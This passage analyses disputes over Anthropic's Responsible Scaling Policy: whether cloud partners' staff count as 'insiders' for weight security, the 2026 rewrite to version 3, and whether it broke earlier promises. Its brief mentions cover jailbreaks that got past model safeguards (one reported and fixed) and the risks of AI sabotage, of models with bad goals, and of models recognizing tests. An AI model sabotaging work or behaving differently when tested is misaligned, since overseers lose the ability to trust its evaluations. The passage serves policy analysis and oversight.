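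Some evidence, however, suggests that "insiders" can include people other than a company's own employees. A commenter searched RAND's report on protecting model weights and found one passage that gave company employees as an *example* of insiders, which implies that there are others. Almost everywhere else, though, the report mentioned only employees. Anthropic also required its cloud partners to have "insider threat protections", so it sometimes used the word for people inside another company. But that requirement treated those people as a danger the partner had to guard against, which is hard to reconcile with leaving them out of the standard.

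Habryka relied a good deal on informal polling. He had asked something like 5–15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and said they agreed with his reading. Claude and Google's Gemini, when given the policy, had also produced answers that supported it. He chose whom to ask and how to word the question, so the polling is weaker evidence than the policy's text. He was 75% confident that a third party acceptable to both sides would prefer his interpretation, and he offered to bet on it. Karnofsky was not convinced that his own reading was the unusual one, though he was not confident either, and he did not accept the bet in the thread.

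The exclusion for about ten state-level groups may fit the cloud companies better than Habryka allowed. He argued that the attack he had in mind would need neither a state's backing nor new methods relying on "0-day" flaws, which the software's maker does not yet know about. But Anthropic had defined these groups by their capabilities, not by the methods they would use in a given attack, and state-level resources were enough without a state's backing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could plausibly have both the capabilities and the resources. Habryka's better argument was that if these companies count, so do many other organizations, and the total can hardly stay near ten. Neither Clinton nor Karnofsky defended Anthropic by arguing that the exclusion covered the cloud companies.

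Habryka inferred the location of the weights from the many regions in which Amazon and Google offered Claude to customers, and from the Microsoft announcement. Clinton and Karnofsky did not dispute that the weights were on partners' machines. But customers cannot see whether those machines have special protections, and Habryka only inferred that they lacked the precautions used in high-security government clouds.

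The charge depends most on the premise that an executive could arrange access to the weights, which is also the hardest premise to check. Habryka pointed to a paper in which Anthropic described what data centers would need before a customer could trust them to protect its data during processing, even from someone with physical access. Most of these requirements were not yet standard practice. He took the paper as a sign that Anthropic's own providers fell short, which is a reasonable inference but not a direct observation.

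One commenter countered that a well-run cloud does not depend on trusting its staff. He cited Amazon's Nitro System, which is designed so that no Amazon employee can access customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the system and found no gaps in Amazon's claims about it. Habryka replied that such designs had a long record of failing against people with unlimited access to the hardware. In a separate exchange, another critic complained that Habryka had not analyzed the other safeguards that companies use when they can't fully trust a provider. Habryka offered to bet at 2:1 odds on the opinion of an independent expert. He also gave two innocent explanations: Anthropic might have arranged unusually strong protections with its providers, or its security team might not have realized how much the policy committed the company to.

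Anthropic could have settled much of the dispute. The ASL-3 standard required it to document how its models would meet the criteria even in a partner's environment. In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic listed attacks on cloud providers among the routes it had considered, and said that partners must have equivalent controls, including audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access. But it covered partners' security in a single table entry, and did not say how it checked that partners complied or whether the controls would hold if a partner's own executives were behind the attack. Clinton had a fair reason not to publish details, since they could help attackers. Habryka had a good case about what Anthropic had promised, but neither side showed publicly whether the company was keeping the promise.

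### The proposed fixes

Habryka suggested three ways to bring Anthropic back into line with what he considered a common-sense reading of its policy. In his order of preference, they were to:

- add an explicit exception for major compute providers;
- use a different word from "insider" for the people Anthropic meant to exclude;
- at the very least, define "insider" in the policy.

None of these would have made the weights any safer. Habryka thought it was fine for Anthropic not to defend against large American competitors, given the tradeoffs, as long as it said so. This fits his statement that he cared about the policy meaning something, and his long-held view that its security commitments were unrealistically ambitious.

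Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify this part of the policy or revise it to fit the threats he thought important. He also said the policy probably should not have included so much specific detail, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will make the most sense. Habryka took no position on the amount of detail, but replied that future versions could in any case be less ambiguous and define their terms in less surprising ways. He granted that he had thought less about the tradeoffs than Karnofsky. He considered the wording a clear and preventable error, though not one that should change anyone's opinion of Anthropic much by itself.

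Anthropic did not adopt any of the three fixes. According to Anthropic's list of versions, version 2.2 stayed in force until version 3.0 replaced it on 24 February 2026, about three months after the post. Version 3.4, of July 2026, had no list of attackers, no exception for compute providers and no definition of "insider". The change log entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 do not mention the subject.

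Anthropic comes closest to making an exception in its recommendations for the whole industry, where it says that companies bound by a shared safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. This could cover a rival that also hosts Claude, but Anthropic does not mention hosting, and the passage concerns models able to automate large amounts of research.

Anthropic now says it will maintain or improve its existing protections for the models that ASL-3 was meant to cover. It recommends that developers show that stealing the weights would not make individuals or relatively small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe. That threat is close to the one Karnofsky had said he was worried about. Anthropic no longer makes a specific promise about corporate espionage teams. It did not explain in any of these versions whether its cloud partners' staff had counted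 as insiders under version 2.2.

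## The 2026 replacement of the policy and the argument over broken promises

Until February 2026, the RSP was a promise about Anthropic's own models, whatever other companies did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, withdrew that commitment.

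### What Anthropic still promises to do alone

Anthropic now lists four kinds of dangerous ability and gives two sets of safeguards for each. It plans to carry out the first set regardless of what its competitors do. The second set contains the safeguards it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep the risk low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the table, SL4 is the second-highest of the five security levels RAND defines.

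| Dangerous ability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it makes individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of the same strength to more uses; advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security at about SL4 |
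| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the systems' abilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating AI research, or doubling the speed of progress | Research new kinds of security, log and analyze all critical development work, test models for bad goals, publish results for outside review | Protection even against top states, probably at about SL4, and against the company's own most privileged insiders, including its chief executive |

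Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it. It makes no such forecast for new weapons, and says it cannot guarantee the safety of AI that automates research. Anthropic now recommends security against states but does not promise it, although many people had expected ASL-4 to require it.

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model at the automated-research level, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has an equally capable model and has not contained the risk.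 Anthropic also admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies.

In place of the old commitments, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of targets with dates that it calls public goals, not "hard commitments". It promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the company's February goal of becoming at least as good at finding jailbreaks of its weapons safeguards as all the outside participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic was moderately confident of doing this by 1 January 2027, and later reported that it had done so on 6 October 2026. This is decent evidence that the goals lead to work, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself.

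The other new requirement is a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must state how much risk remains, whether it is following its own industry recommendations, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the dangers competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it did to warn the public and push for regulation. It must get an outside review only if a report covers a model at the automated-research level and leaves out important information. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out eight claims about the risk from misaligned models, then lists ways the company could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

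The latest version with a confirmed text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July. Anthropic has made several smaller changes since February:

- Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it.
- Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons as the ability to replace scarce world-class specialists.
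- Version 3.4 narrowed the automated-research threshold, so that it does not count if AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It also reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200.

The board can still change any of this after consulting the Trust.

### The case for the change

When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic said the old policy had led it to build better safeguards and had encouraged other companies to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but this had mostly not happened. Its tests could no longer show that the biological risk was low, but didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the results came in. American politics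 had turned against regulation, and Anthropic thought the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible to achieve alone. It could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

To illustrate the difficulty, Anthropic quoted RAND's statement that SL5, its highest security level, is "currently not possible". This is weaker support than it looks, because Anthropic itself recommends only about SL4.

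Karnofsky made the more specific case in the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had pushed for the change since February 2025 and led the work on it. He wrote that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the ASL-4 thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors, at least while it could not prove the danger to others.

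He also said the old policy was distorting the company's judgment, because declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. One commenter replied that if Anthropic was tempted to misstate its risks, its ability to govern itself was in question, and that it had responded by removing the consequences. Karnofsky answered that feeling pressure is not a failure of governance. The change probably makes honest assessments easier to write, but it also means that less depends on them.

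### Habryka's complaint

In the comments, Habryka said he appreciated Karnofsky's post as a reckoning with "bad implicit promises". He thought parts of the old policy had never been achievable, so he was not asking for it back. But he considered the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise" and still held Anthropic responsible for letting people rely on that promise.

He based this mostly on private conversations. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He had been asking them about a different promise, not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which he thought Anthropic had broken. Many of them disputed that, and told him that the RSP, unlike any such vague assurance, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Habryka accepted that the text had always allowed revisions. But he complained that employees had often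 dismissed or insulted people who predicted that Anthropic would use that power, and he quoted Hubinger's 2023 remarks about "exceedingly lazy takes" as an example.

Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen very few specifics about who promised what to whom, mostly just the Hubinger quotation. This criticism is fair, because nobody can check Habryka's dozen conversations. However, Anthropic itself had called the policy a public commitment, and Karnofsky conceded in his post that Anthropic was responsible for how easy it had been to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

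Habryka also concluded more broadly that "If-then commitments are dead." He thought the AI safety community had put roughly 60% of its talent and funding into plans built on such commitments, including tests for dangerous capabilities. In his view, it should instead have been pressing governments to slow AI down directly, for example through liability laws or limits on data centers.

Karnofsky thought this was the wrong lesson. He had seen even less political appetite for slowing AI immediately, and said interest in testing predated if-then commitments. Habryka then conceded he had overstated how much work the RSP was responsible for. He had first said that most safety work at Anthropic had been oriented around it, but now put the share at 15–20% of the company's work.

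### Whether a policy that can change can be a promise

Hubinger said the quotation was irrelevant. In 2023 he had been answering the claim that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, and the text did make that clear. He said nobody in that exchange had argued that the conditions were clear but that Anthropic might change them.

Habryka answered that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He said a pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because if they did not, they would rewrite the policy. He pointed out that the original complaint had been about when Anthropic would *actually* pause. In his view, an honest reply would have been that the RSP described the company's current intentions and that the company promised only to follow a procedure and announce any changes.

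In Habryka's analogy, a LessWrong user worries that the site will share their private messages, and Habryka indignantly replies that the privacy policy clearly forbids it. A week later, he changes the policy under a clause that lets him do so and sends the messages to strangers. When the user objects, he says he had only been describing the policy as it stood.

The analogy is a good reply to Hubinger's tone. If someone asks whether they can rely on a policy, it is misleading to scold them for not reading it and leave out that its author can rewrite it. But the analogy makes Anthropic look worse than it was in one respect. The user had already sent the messages and could not get them back, whereas Anthropic announced its change before it said that any model had reached the ASL-4 thresholds. People who had taken jobs because of the old policy are closer to the user's position.

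Hubinger was also largely right about what the 2023 argument had covered. Habryka now said it had included the worry about revisions, but his objection at the time was that Anthropic could finish the security work whenever it liked. He addressed the possibility that Anthropic would replace its commitments only when someone asked about it on the prediction market.

In a different defense, Karnofsky said that RSPs, as he understood them, were never meant to make careful companies stop while others carried on. METR's original 2023 proposal, which he had worked on, suggested an exception for a company that thought competitors were creating unacceptable risks. A commenter quoted a later paper in which Karnofsky described if-then commitments as including delays "if needed", but the same paper discussed "escape clauses" for cases where a competitor ignored such commitments.

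Habryka accepted that this was true of Karnofsky and said Karnofsky had always been clear and consistent. But he said the Anthropic employees he had spoken to had never told him that the policy depended on what other companies did. He argued that Anthropic could have written this down if that was the intention.

The earlier versions give each of them some support. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had *always* said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That describes the footnote added in October 2024 quite well, but it describes version 1.0 poorly, since that version allowed a substantial loosening only in something close to a world emergency. METR's escape clause also required the company to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic never used such a clause. Karnofsky thought that using it would alarm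 nobody and would teach other companies that they could scrap their commitments when they became inconvenient. He preferred what he called "a principled revision".

Both he and Hubinger stressed that RSPs were supposed to lead to regulation. Hubinger said he had always been extremely clear about this, and that people should expect less from RSPs now that such regulation is extremely unlikely. His 2023 post supports his claim to have been clear. But Anthropic's promise to pause was not conditional on such laws passing. One commenter also questioned whether regulation had failed to arrive, because the European Union's code of practice says AI companies should go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

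One objection is that commitments mean little if a company can revise them at any time. Karnofsky replied that this revision had taken him about a year of hard work. So the old policy bound Anthropic to some extent, because its leaders could not drop it on a whim. But a slow procedure gives outsiders little protection against a change that the leaders want, as they did here.

### How Habryka's predictions held up

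Habryka's strongest claim to have predicted the change concerns ASL-4. He wrote that for years he had told people, online and at events, that no AI company could secure its weights against state-backed hackers, and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it. He summed up with "I told you so". Employees had told him that the company was on track and would pause if it failed. Some said he should defer to Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief. Habryka described his own background in computer security as amateur.

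He thought the mistake had done harm outside Anthropic too. People would tell him that America had to beat China to powerful AI. When he objected that China would simply steal the weights, they said he must be wrong, because Anthropic had committed to preventing that.

Events went as he says he predicted, and for the reason he gave. Karnofsky even wrote that he had himself thought state-proof security unachievable if powerful AI came soon, but had considered it a good goal to start from. The prediction is harder to document, however. Habryka named Greenblatt as someone who could confirm it, but Greenblatt's confirmation is not on record, and neither is a dated public statement from those years in which Habryka says that Anthropic would drop ASL-4 security. What he is known to have written in advance is less specific:

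| Date | What Habryka wrote | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The security commitments would not make Anthropic stop scaling; he bet on this | No such pause is known, and Anthropic has replaced the commitments |
| October 2024 | He had thought Anthropic unlikely to stick with its original ASL-3 security commitments | He wrote this just after the first rewrite, but before Anthropic excluded more insiders in 2025 and dropped the standard in 2026 |
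| November 2025 | The security commitments were unrealistically ambitious | Anthropic gave a similar reason for the rewrite three months later |

The first and third entries seem to conflict, but only over ASL-3. In 2023 Habryka called the ASL-3 requirements a checklist. In 2026 he said that the ASL-4 requirements and some of the ASL-3 text had never been achievable. His 2023 comment was not about ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined.

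He changed his mind about ASL-3, at least in part. The text had also changed, from a long list of measures to a required result. He later called its promise to stop corporate espionage teams unachievable, but version 1.0 had also mentioned corporate spies among the attackers who should be unlikely to succeed, so he could have raised the problem in 2023.

Karnofsky's account of the ASL-3 work helps reconcile Habryka's two descriptions of the standard. He said people inside Anthropic disagreed about what it required. Some thought the company had to stop even technical employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he called unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met this less demanding standard even without some of the controls it had worked hardest on. Meeting the standard was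 therefore either fairly easy or close to impossible, depending on the reading. Habryka's 2023 description matched the easier reading, and his 2025 description was closer to the harder one. On either reading, he expected that the policy would not force Anthropic to stop.

Habryka's argument about jailbreaks was weaker. Karnofsky counted resistance to them as a partial success of the RSP. Habryka doubted this, estimating that anyone could get past the safeguards of basically any model with about ten hours' work. A commenter pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic had excluded from its claim, and Habryka said he might be wrong. The people behind the example then said that they had later got past the biological safeguards too, but that this had taken about 40 hours and the weakness was fixed after they reported it.

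There is no record of Habryka writing about versions 3.1 to 3.4, but events that autumn bear on his argument. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models, and did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. Version 2.2 of the policy required ASL-4 security at a very similar point. If it had still been in force, Anthropic would probably have been close to having to meet that standard, pause or rewrite the policy.

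On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called pausing AI *development* "infeasible and undesirable" and described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. This fits Habryka's view that Anthropic pauses when its leaders think it should. It also partly supports Karnofsky, who had said that Anthropic might still choose to pause without having promised to.
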